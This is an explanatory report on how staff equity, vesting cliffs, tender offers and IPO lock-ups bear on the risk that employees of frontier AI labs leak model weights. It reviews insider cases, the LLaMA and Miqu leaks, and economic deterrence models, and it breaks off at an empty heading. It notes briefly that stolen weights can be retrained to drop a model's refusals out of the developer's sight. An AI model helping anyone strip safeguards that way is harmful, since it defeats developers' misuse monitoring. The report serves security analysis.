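# How employee equity and IPO lock-ups affect the risk that AI lab staff leak model weights

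## Model weights, staff equity and the ways a model can leave a lab

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, pay their staff heavily in company shares. Some of those staff also work directly with the files that contain the models. Nobody could reverse a leak of these files, and an employee who leaked them would risk losing shares often worth millions of dollars. How much the employee risks depends on the terms of the shares and on timing, because someone who has already sold has less to lose than someone still waiting to sell.

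### The weights file

A large language model is a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model does its job well, which takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. The finished numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without its developer. The American nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) called them "the crown jewels of an AI organization's work".

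Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of running the model. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those figures are from 2024, and prices have changed since. To run the stolen model, the thief needs only chips and the model's architecture, meaning the design of the network that the weights fit into. The structure of the weights file may reveal that design.

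A company cannot revoke a leaked copy of a model's weights the way it can cancel a customer's account or change a stolen password. The copy works as well as the original, and because copying leaves the original in place, the company may not notice the loss. Whoever holds the copy can retrain the model to drop its refusals, out of sight of the developer's monitoring for misuse. If the weights are posted publicly online, other people will copy them, and a court order can reach only the copies someone can find. By RAND's count in 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

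Labs have other secrets, most of which are easier to take than model weights. These include source code (the software that trains the model and serves it to customers), training methods (which data to use, in what order and with which techniques) and product plans, which matter mainly until launch. RAND pointed out that an architecture is so much smaller than the weights that it can leave "in the mind of an engineer", and that far more people need to know it. Much the same is true of training methods. Nobody can memorize several terabytes of weights, and moving two terabytes at one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, which gives a monitoring system time to detect the transfer. Most people who use a model at work also don't need to read the weights file, so a company can restrict access to weights more tightly than it can restrict what its engineers know.

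However, stolen weights would give a thief little help in building the next model. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argued that weights reveal the architecture and not much else about how the developer built the model. An exception would be a model trained on its developer's internal documents, since a thief might be able to extract some of the developer's secrets by prompting it.

### Four different acts

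A leak is any unauthorized release of weights or confidential information by someone with legitimate access, whether it goes to the public, a rival or a government. Security specialists call people with this access insiders, whether they are employees, contractors or partners. In everyday use, "leaking" covers at least four acts with different motives and very different consequences.

One way a model can leave a lab is through someone selling secrets, or carrying them to a new employer or a foreign state. The motive is usually gain, and both sides want to keep the deal quiet. In an admittedly hurried post, Banerjee guessed that a state might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, but gave reasons to doubt it. The buyer would lack the chips to undercut the developer's prices and would learn little about training. The stolen model would also be worth little extra if free models trail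 the best ones by only a couple of months. Banerjee saw more value in an unreleased model, above all one that speeds up AI research. Staff are the people most likely to have access to such a model.

An employee might instead publish the weights out of a belief that everyone should have them. Nobody pays for this, and the leak has to be public to succeed. Banerjee thought it very unlikely that ideological hackers would manage it and expected states to avoid it because of the diplomatic consequences, but that argument concerns outsiders, who have to break in first. An insider may already have access, and losing shares may matter little to someone acting on principle.

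Staff leak to the press far more often than they leak weights, usually by sharing a memo or talking to a reporter. Much of what the public knows about staff shares at these companies came from such leaks. News reports of OpenAI's share sales, for example, rely on unnamed people familiar with the deals. A leak of this kind can embarrass a company or help a competitor, but it does not let anyone run the model.

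An employee may also report wrongdoing or danger, usually to a regulator or through an internal channel. Such a report is a protected disclosure if the law shields the employee from retaliation for making it. The employee hands over evidence of the problem, which hardly ever needs to include the weights themselves.

A contract that takes shares away from anyone who "discloses confidential information" does not distinguish between staff who sell a model and staff who contact a regulator. An engineer who would never sell a model may read the clause as a warning not to call a regulator. Anyone drafting share terms to prevent theft has to account for that reading.

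### How a grant becomes money

Staff at AI labs mostly hold options or restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, generally what the share was worth on the day of the grant. If the company grows, the holder can still pay the old price for a share that is now worth far more. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a free share once they have met certain conditions. OpenAI formerly used a more unusual instrument, the profit unit, which Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, described as essentially a right to future OpenAI profits. Staff sold some of these units at a price that implied a company valuation of roughly $27 billion.

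The table follows an invented engineer who joins a private lab with a grant of 48,000 restricted stock units spread over four years. The prices are round numbers and the example ignores tax.

| Month | Event | Vested shares held | Unvested shares | Cash received so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Joins | 0 | 48,000 | $0 |
| 12 | Cliff ends | 12,000 | 36,000 | $0 |
| 18 | Sells 3,000 in a tender offer at $50 | 15,000 | 30,000 | $150,000 |
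| 30 | Company lists at $80; lock-up begins | 27,000 | 18,000 | $150,000 |
| 36 | Lock-up ends; sells 20,000 at $80 | 13,000 | 12,000 | $1.75 million |
| 48 | Last shares vest | 25,000 | 0 | $1.75 million |

Vesting is the schedule by which employees come to own their shares, and the cliff is the initial period of employment during which nothing vests. The cliff usually lasts a year, after which the first 25% of the grant vests, according to Walker (2025) in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. Companies impose it to avoid giving stock to people who leave quickly or fail to work out (HR Grapevine, 2025). The labs have been dropping it. OpenAI cut its cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the cliff altogether, which lets new hires own some shares almost from the start. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period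 for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) added that xAI had made a similar change that summer. According to Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, OpenAI wanted new hires to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested.

Staff at a private company can own shares without being able to sell them readily. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had no public market for its stock before it listed in November 2026, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Staff in that position generally wait for a liquidity event, an occasion when they can turn shares into cash. The usual one is a tender offer, a sale organized by the company in which staff may sell to approved buyers, normally outside investors. In August 2026, though, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备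 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site.

The company also decides who may sell in a tender offer. OpenAI's earlier tender rules made it harder for former employees to sell and penalized those who had gone to competitors. Fortune (2024) reported that, after criticism, OpenAI told staff in June 2024 that current and former employees would be able to take part equally. Someone who owns vested shares outright can therefore still depend on the company's goodwill to get any money for them.

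Tax makes the wait to sell shares worse, because employees may owe tax on shares before they can sell any to pay it, as HR Reporter's *AI liquidity* explained. Many private companies avoid this by adding a second condition to restricted stock units, so that they vest only when the company lists or is bought. An engineer on those terms can work for years without any units vesting.

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Existing shareholders, including staff, normally sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after the IPO, so that heavy selling does not push down the price. The customary period is 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Anthropic instead let staff sell a portion of their shares immediately, as Märkische Oderzeitung's *Anthropic-Börsengang* (2026) reported.

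Even after a lock-up ends, listed companies commonly let staff trade only in set windows, typically the weeks after quarterly results, because employees may know things the market does not. An employee who wants to sell steadily can adopt a trading plan under US Rule 10b5-1, which schedules sales in advance and guards against charges of insider trading.

An employee who commits misconduct can lose equity through forfeiture or a clawback. Forfeiture is the loss of shares the employee has not yet earned, or has earned on a condition later broken. A clawback lets the company take back vested shares, or the money from selling them. If the invented lab dismisses its engineer for a leak on the day it lists, the engineer forfeits 18,000 unvested shares, worth $1.44 million. Six months later the engineer would forfeit $960,000 of unvested shares, and at month 48 there would be none left to forfeit.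 The company could then recover the vested shares only through a clawback. In practice, companies often grant more shares along the way, so employees continue to hold some that are unvested.

### How much money is involved

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a staff of roughly 4,000, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. NCEO's *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation* reports that this was 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year each went public. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts total stock pay at 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with a typical figure of about 6% for the other companies.

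Staff have already turned much of this equity into cash. By June 2026, OpenAI had run at least eight share sales in five years and delivered more than $9 billion to employees, according to HR Reporter, so the August buyback takes the total to around $16 billion. In the October 2025 sale, current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*. Business Today's *OpenAI employees cash out billions as AI boom creates new tech millionaires* (2026) reported that more than 600 people took part and about 75 of them reached the $30 million limit. Those 75 would account for roughly a third of the money, with the others averaging about $8 million each.

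The best figures for Anthropic come from its final prospectus, which lists about 1.77 billion shares under staff options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. In *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), EconoTimes calculated that these shares were worth $232.5 billion at the IPO price of $83, or about $43.9 million for each of some 5,300 employees. The options have an average exercise price of $2.91, so exercising all of them would cost their holders about $5.2 billion, which would reduce the total only slightly.

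That average is a poor guide to what any one employee holds. Early employees surely hold far more than recent hires, former staff may own some of the options, and the count leaves out shares that employees already own outright. The average also isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's $1.5 million, which is one year's stock pay, because Anthropic's figure covers every outstanding award at the IPO price. Still, wealth on this scale extends beyond a few founders. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires* (2026) put the number of new millionaires at 5,100, nearly the whole staff.

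The restricted stock units matter more for the risk of leaks. EconoTimes noted that none had met its service condition as of the day after pricing, so staff had yet to earn any of them. At $83 a share, the units are worth about $85 billion, or $16 million per employee on average.

### What equity might do

Equity may reduce the chance of a leak, since a person with $16 million still to vest has a strong reason to stay at the company and keep the rules. It may also discourage employees from reporting a danger if they are unsure whether the law or their contract will protect the report, because they could lose the same $16 million. Once staff have sold their shares, they may no longer have this financial reason to stay or keep the rules.

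On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether staff would now leave. Employees who leave take what they know with them, but they should lose their access to the weights when they go. An employee who sells most of a large stake and stays is a harder case, because they keep the same access and have less to forfeit.

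So far staff have not rushed to sell. In October 2025 OpenAI allowed employees to sell more than $10 billion of stock and they sold about two-thirds of that, which Fortune (2025) took as a possible sign of confidence in the company's long-term prospects. In early 2026 Anthropic's staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, which 金融界 attributed to some of them expecting a better price after the IPO. Many employees will keep a large stake for years if Fortune's reading is right, but if they were only waiting for a better price, that wait is now ending for Anthropic's staff.

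## Checking the record: what insiders at AI companies have taken

No employee of a frontier AI company is publicly known to have leaked the weights of a closed model, meaning one its developer does not offer for download. Prosecutors and companies have accused staff of taking chip documents, confidential files and recordings of meetings, and a jury has convicted one engineer. Weights have leaked at least twice, but apparently through outsiders to whom the developer had given a copy.

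The record contains little information about employees' stock, which comes up in three of the cases below. One engineer sold about $7 million of stock just before he quit, another allegedly told a recruiter he would stay until his stock vested, and a researcher lost his job shortly before his first shares were due to vest.

### Chip documents from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The files described the hardware and software of the data centers where Google trains large AI models, and some held chip blueprints, but they did not include a model.

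Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal cloud account, according to trial evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese startup, then founded another and became its chief executive. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

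According to the 2024 indictment, Google discovered most of this only after Ding had resigned. It noticed a further upload that December and accepted his signed statement that he had deleted the material. After he resigned, it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. It then searched his older network activity and found the uploads from the previous year.

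In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, which separates economic espionage from ordinary trade secret theft. The theft convictions stand, although the judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported.

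Each theft count carries up to ten years in prison, and the court had scheduled sentencing for September 1. Ding was appealing by October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Defendants normally appeal after sentencing, so the judge had probably sentenced him by then. The US government also sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him in October, including his startup and an investment firm.

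Ding's Google stock played no part in the charges. Google is a listed company, so he could have sold vested shares on the stock market without waiting for a tender offer. He presumably had some unvested shares throughout, as most Google engineers do, but they did not stop him. He also stood to gain equity from the Chinese companies. The indictment said the first had offered him shares along with a salary and bonus, and as a founder he would have owned part of the second.

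### A share sale and a copied codebase

The case closest to the worry about share sales involves Xuechen Li, an engineer at xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded. Li joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers and had access to components across the company's technology, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. He resigned in July 2025 to join OpenAI, and xAI sued him the following month.

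According to xAI's complaint, Li sold about $7 million of xAI stock in two transactions and received the last $2.2 million on July 25. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files to personal storage the same day and resigned three days later. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reported xAI's claim that, when confronted, he admitted in writing, with a criminal attorney present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to hide it. xAI said it had spotted the copying in a routine review of security logs.

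Published accounts of the complaint disagree about the date of the first sale, which was for $4.7 million. PPC Land dates it to July 23, while The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI* dates it to June. The difference matters a little, because two sales in three days look more like someone preparing to leave than two sales spread over a month or more.

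xAI itself arranged the second sale. Its filings say it did so because it valued Li's work and wanted to keep him. If the complaint is right, the company paid $2.2 million to retain someone who had already accepted a job at OpenAI with a start date of August 19, and he copied its files the day the money arrived.

Li may have decided to leave before selling stock, with both the sale and the alleged copying following from that decision. Someone who has decided to leave a private company has good reason to sell first, since the next chance may be a year away. This explanation fits the sequence of events at least as well as the idea that cashing out freed Li to steal. If so, delaying the sale might have delayed the departure without preventing the theft.

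Li also probably gave up a good deal of stock by leaving. After 17 months on a standard four-year vesting schedule, almost two-thirds of an employee's original grant is still unvested. Employees who resign forfeit those shares whether or not they take anything, so unvested stock can deter theft only to the extent that it deters resignation.

The court in xAI's case against Li issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order meant to prevent harm while a case proceeds. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI* notes that the court found in that order that xAI was likely to succeed on its trade secret claim. Judges make such findings early and on limited evidence, and this one is not a ruling that Li stole anything.

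xAI has done worse against OpenAI, which it sued separately for allegedly poaching its staff and encouraging them to take secrets, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without allowing xAI to amend its complaint, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Those rulings concerned what OpenAI had done and left the claim against Li where it was.

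### A recorder behind a television

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in one of its San Francisco conference rooms. Executives often used the room for internal meetings and briefings with government officials. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer and Saudi national, on October 9, and OpenAI fired him.

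ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, described how investigators came to suspect Alfozan. The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. Footage from elsewhere in the office showed him near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. He had also repeatedly queried a workplace tool about meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and it filmed him checking behind the television.

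Prosecutors have charged him with one offense, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

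The alleged motive is disputed. Prosecutors said in a court filing that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). He had a one-way ticket there for October 12, at the start of his parental leave, and kept a note titled "Riyadh tasks" that included finding an apartment. Prosecutors also said the Saudi government first paid for his wife and son's tickets, and that a Saudi military official later rebooked them. Alfozan's lawyer answered that the official was a relative by marriage and that Alfozan's wife left because of a visa problem.

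Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, many of which discuss "what may be trade secrets". They date the recorder in the television to about September 28, so if they are right about the earlier recordings, those presumably came from another device or an earlier visit. Investigators found a second recorder in a bag he had left in the building. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which cites CNBC's coverage, the defense says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered agent for Saudi Arabia.

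On November 24 a magistrate judge agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, over prosecutors' objection. He was to pay half and three friends were to guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. Jury selection is due to begin on January 20.

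Prosecutors allege in their filing that when the royal asked Alfozan when he planned to leave OpenAI, he replied that he would not go until his stock vested. He had joined in July 2025, when OpenAI's vesting cliff was six months. If he replied in 2025, he may have meant the cliff; if he replied later, he may have meant a further batch of shares.

If this account is accurate, unvested shares kept Alfozan at OpenAI, inside the building with a staff badge, for months after someone abroad had begun recruiting him. A retention grant keeps an employee whose loyalty has shifted just as well as it keeps a loyal one. The allegation is untested, and it comes from a filing meant to persuade a judge that he would flee. Still, it is a reason to doubt that more unvested stock always means less risk.

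### When the company and the employee disagree about what a leak is

In April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on the safety of future AI systems. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety preparations with three outside researchers for feedback, after checking it for sensitive material. He also said that he had earlier sent board members a memo criticizing the company's security, and that this had angered its leadership.

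The blogger thezvi added in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that OpenAI's board resign. He also cautioned that this was only one side of the story. More than a week after the interview appeared, OpenAI had not responded. No court has examined who was right, and nobody alleged that weights were involved.

Aschenbrenner said he lost his job just before his equity's vesting cliff, with close to $1 million at stake. He said OpenAI still offered him the shares but that he would not sign the exit agreement that came with them. This is the only one of these cases in which we can see how an employee weighed equity against something else. It shows that at least one person valued being able to speak more than the equity, but not how many colleagues would have done the same.

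A company's list of leakers may include people who believed they were asking for advice or raising a concern. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called mishandling of sensitive information, a charge they dispute. Counting such dismissals alongside Ding's thefts would inflate the number of insiders who meant harm, but leaving them out would mean accepting the employees' accounts without verification.

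### Secrets that leave in conversation

Most information that leaves an AI lab probably gets out by word of mouth. Researchers at competing companies studied together, share apartments and go to the same parties, and many have worked for two or three of the labs. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), his essay series on the future of AI, Aschenbrenner complained that staff talked about their employers' secrets at parties in San Francisco. He had a motive to say so after his dismissal, but few people in the industry seem to have been surprised.

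Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code. An engineer can pass these on in conversation, which no monitoring system will record.

Trade secret law covers only some of what engineers take to a new job. Judge Lin dismissed xAI's suit, holding that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft of trade secrets. Engineers who change jobs may use their general skill and experience, but even they have difficulty telling that experience apart from a secret. A forfeiture clause would have the same problem, because the company would need to learn of the conversation and then show that the information was confidential.

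Weights cannot leave this way, so the steady loss of ideas between labs is weak evidence about how often anyone would take a model.

### Two models that outsiders released

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Meta has never publicly identified the person. It was sending the weights to many people outside the company, so one of them probably passed the files on.

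The second case began in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. People who tested it suspected it came from the French developer Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed this within days and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The file was a compressed copy of an older model, and Mistral had watermarked it with a hidden pattern that helps a developer recognize its own work.

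RAND's count of one or arguably two leaked frontier models probably refers to these releases. They look most like ideological or careless leaks, in which someone thinks others would enjoy having the model. Nobody broke into a closely guarded system in either case, and neither leaker seems to have made any money.

As far as anyone knows, neither person held shares in the developer. Vesting schedules and lock-ups don't deter a customer's engineer or a university researcher, so equity doesn't protect the copies of its weights that a lab gives to partners. Contracts with those partners can impose penalties, but the partner pays them, and the employee who leaks may lose only a job.

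### Thefts by people on their way out

Six or seven cases are too few to show a pattern, so a larger sample has to come from outside AI. CERT, a cybersecurity center at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected hundreds of cases of insider crime at American organizations. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) analyzes 48 of these cases, all thefts of material such as source code, designs and business plans.

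CERT's researchers found two main types of insider who steal intellectual property. The "entitled independent" acts alone and takes work they contributed to, often feeling that it belongs to them, and usually after some disappointment at work. The "ambitious leader" recruits others to help gather material for a larger plan, such as founding a competing business or supplying a foreign organization. The researchers also found that few insiders stole intellectual property to sell it. Most wanted it for a new job, their own business or a foreign organization they meant to help.

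A later CERT report, *A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (2012), added that many of these insiders stole within 30 days of leaving. It advised employers to watch departing staff most closely during that month.

The AI cases match this fairly well. Li's alleged copying came three days before he resigned, and the alleged motive was a new job. Alfozan had not resigned, but prosecutors allege he was making recordings within weeks of a one-way flight. Ding had his own startup, as CERT's ambitious leaders often did, though he seems to have worked mostly alone. His timing fits less well. His final download fell inside the 30 days, but his uploads ended about eight months before he left, so an employer that checked only his last month would have missed almost all of the copying.

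CERT's findings also suggest that shares are a weak deterrent to theft. People who have already lined up another job have largely accepted losing their unvested stock, and the new employer may be compensating them for it. The threat of a clawback might still deter them.

These cases are old, and the thieves had far less wealth at stake than a frontier lab engineer. Someone with $16 million in unvested equity may behave differently from an aggrieved product designer with a pension. CERT's sample can't show whether this is true, because it includes no one with that much at stake.

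### The cases nobody finds

Every case above became public because somebody noticed something and then chose to act on it. Both steps distort the sample.

Careless insiders are more likely to be caught. Ding used his own cloud account at the company he was stealing from, and Alfozan allegedly went back to check his recorder after OpenAI had installed a camera. A more careful insider might leave no evidence. No employee is known to have leaked model weights, which is somewhat reassuring because a model published online would be hard to miss, but a secret sale to a foreign state might never be discovered.

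Employers also look hardest at people who are leaving. They review the logs of someone who has just resigned to join a competitor, as Google did with Ding, but seldom those of a colleague who stays for years. Thefts may therefore seem to cluster around resignation partly because that is when companies look for them. CERT's 30-day finding has the same weakness, because CERT drew on cases that had already come to light.

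Companies then decide which of the thefts they discover to make public. A lab preparing to sell shares would rather not tell investors that an engineer took its code, so it may quietly dismiss the engineer and accept a promise to delete the files. A lawsuit is more attractive when the engineer has joined a bitter rival, and xAI and OpenAI were already fighting in court when xAI sued Li. Prosecutors also choose which cases to pursue, and they have put much effort into those with a foreign connection. The fact that both criminal defendants here are foreign nationals reflects those choices as much as it reflects who steals, so it would be a poor basis for deciding which staff to trust.

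The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. To learn whether selling shares makes theft more likely, we would need to know how many people sold shares and took nothing. Hundreds of people sold in OpenAI's October 2025 sale alone, and Li is one person. Even if xAI's complaint is entirely true, his case shows only that a large sale and a theft can happen on the same day, not whether one affects the other.

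### The cases compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026. Entries marked "alleged" rest on a complaint, a charge or one party's account.

| Case | What left | Role and access | Shares | Motive | How it came to light | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Over 2,000 pages on chips and data centers | Software engineer | Not part of the charges | Startup in China | Further upload, then a search of old logs | Guilty of trade secret theft; espionage verdicts overturned; appealing |
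| Xuechen Li, xAI | Confidential files (alleged) | Early engineer with broad access | Sold about $7 million shortly before quitting (alleged) | Job at OpenAI (alleged) | Log review, according to xAI | Early order found xAI's claim likely to succeed |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Recordings of meetings (alleged) | Product engineer; no right to use the room | Waiting for stock to vest (alleged) | Unclear; prosecutors point to Saudi ties | Staff found the recorder; a camera filmed him | Pleaded not guilty; jury selection January 20 |
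| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Internal information (alleged) | Safety researcher | Near his cliff, with close to $1 million at stake, by his account | Outside comments on a document, by his account | Not public | Dismissed in 2024; disputes the reason |
| LLaMA, Meta | Model weights | Probably an approved outside recipient | None known | Unknown | Public post on 4chan | Copies remain in circulation |
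| Miqu, Mistral | Compressed weights of an older model | Employee of a customer | None known | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral | Public post on Hugging Face | Mistral confirmed the leak |

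## Working out what an employee would gain and lose by leaking

The known cases are too few to show whether shares deter leaks, but we can estimate what an employee would lose by leaking and when that loss would shrink. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s, mostly whether to take bribes, steal or slack off at work. Much of this research relies on the idea of a forfeitable bond, which is money that people get back only if they behave honestly.

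### Pay as a bond

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how a government could stop its police and inspectors from taking bribes. In their scheme, an officer pays a deposit on joining, receives the equivalent of interest on it while in the job, and gets it back on retirement. An officer caught taking bribes loses both the job and the deposit.

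The deposit has to be larger than the bribe because the officer may not be caught. Suppose an officer could take a bribe of $10,000 and has a one in five chance of getting caught. With a deposit of $50,000, the expected loss is one fifth of $50,000, which equals the bribe. In general, the deposit must be at least the gain divided by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in a hundred, deterring the same bribe takes a deposit of $1 million.

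Employers rarely ask new staff for a deposit, but they can create a similar bond by delaying pay. Lazear (1986), in *Incentive Contracts*, described a model of this kind that he had published in 1979. The employer pays workers less than they produce when they are young and more than they produce when they are old, and adds a pension that depends on good conduct. A worker who loses the job mid-career gives up the better-paid years. Unvested shares work in much the same way, but over four years instead of a whole career.

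Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, found that delayed pay gives new workers little to lose because it takes time to build up. In their model, new workers shirk until the sum at stake is large enough. One remedy Akerlof and Katz mentioned is to give recent hires work that is easy to monitor and move them to more responsible jobs later.

An employee who leaks stands to lose the amount by which their job pays more than the next best one. For a new engineer, that amount may be small even though all of their shares are unvested, because the shares are mostly pay for future work and another lab might offer a similar grant. The amount can grow quickly if the share price rises. If the price triples in the year after an engineer receives an $8 million grant, and a quarter of the grant vests, the unvested shares are worth $18 million, which few rivals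 would match.

*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz et al., 1989) points out that employers monitor their staff a great deal, although in theory holding a large enough bond would make monitoring almost unnecessary. Bank of America, for example, had 20 people monitoring 3,500 employees in its credit card division, at a cost of about $1 million a year. The economists thought the most likely explanations were that courts refuse to enforce contract terms they regard as penalties, and that harsh punishments damage morale.

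An employer that holds a large bond also has a reason to accuse honest staff and keep the money. Dickens and colleagues argued that giving the forfeited money to charity would not solve this, because the employer could still threaten forfeiture to make someone work harder or accept lower pay. They doubted that this problem limits bonds at the typical firm, but it may matter more at an AI lab, where a single dismissal can return millions of dollars of shares to the company. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, dismissing Aschenbrenner just before his cliff would make colleagues wonder whether his equity was a motive. Lang (1987) pointed out in *Why Was There Mandatory Retirement?* that workers discount a bond by the chance that the firm will take it, so staff who distrust their employer have less reason to behave well to protect their shares.

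### The expected loss from a leak

Consider an invented engineer who can reach the weights and holds $10 million of shares. The calculation needs six inputs:

- U, the engineer's unvested shares: $4 million
- V, vested shares the engineer still holds: $6 million
- c, the part of V that the company can take back: either none (0) or all (1)
- d, the fall in the share price after a public leak: 10%
- q, the chance that the company identifies the leaker: 50%
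- S, other penalties, such as legal costs, lost earnings and prison: $3 million

These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured q or d for a leak of frontier weights, and people would disagree widely about what sum of money is as bad as a year in prison. The expected loss is:

**q[U + cV + d(1 − c)V + S] + (1 − q)d(U + V)**

The first half covers the case where the company identifies the engineer, who then loses the unvested shares, any vested shares the company can take back, 10% of the value of the rest, and S. The second half covers the case where the company doesn't identify the engineer, who keeps all the shares, though they are now worth 10% less. Leaking is profitable when the gain exceeds this expected loss.

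Suppose first that the company cannot take back vested shares. If it identifies the engineer who leaked, the engineer loses $7.6 million: $4 million of unvested shares, $0.6 million from the fall in the share price and $3 million in other penalties. Otherwise, the engineer loses only $1 million, from the fall in the share price. If the chance of being identified is 50%, the expected loss is $4.3 million. The table gives the same calculation for other positions.

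| Engineer's position | Company cannot take back vested shares (c = 0) | Company can take them all back (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $4m unvested, $6m vested and held | $4.3m | $7.0m |
| $4m unvested, $6m vested and sold | $3.7m | $3.7m |
| All $10m vested and held | $2.5m | $7.0m |
| All $10m vested and sold | $1.5m | $1.5m |
| Resigning anyway, $6m vested and held | $2.1m | $4.8m |

When the company cannot take back vested shares, vesting lowers the engineer's expected loss from leaking more than selling does. The expected loss drops from $4.3 million to $2.5 million when the last $4 million of shares vest, even if the engineer sells nothing. Selling the entire $10 million afterwards lowers it by only another $1 million. So a company that worries about staff cashing out should worry at least as much about when their shares vest.

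The last row covers an engineer who has already decided to resign, as Li allegedly had. Leaving out the unvested shares roughly halves the expected loss, which is consistent with CERT's finding about thefts by departing staff.

How much these differences matter depends on how much the employee would gain by leaking. If a rival offered $2 million for some files, that would be less than every figure in the table except the $1.5 million for an engineer who has sold everything. A state might pay far more. At Banerjee's very rough guess of $100 million for a frontier model, and a 50% chance of getting caught, the engineer would need $200 million at stake for the expected loss to match the payment. That is more than four times the average Anthropic employee's awards at the IPO. Equity could plausibly outweigh a better job offer, but hardly a payment of that size from a state.

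### How much a lock-up adds

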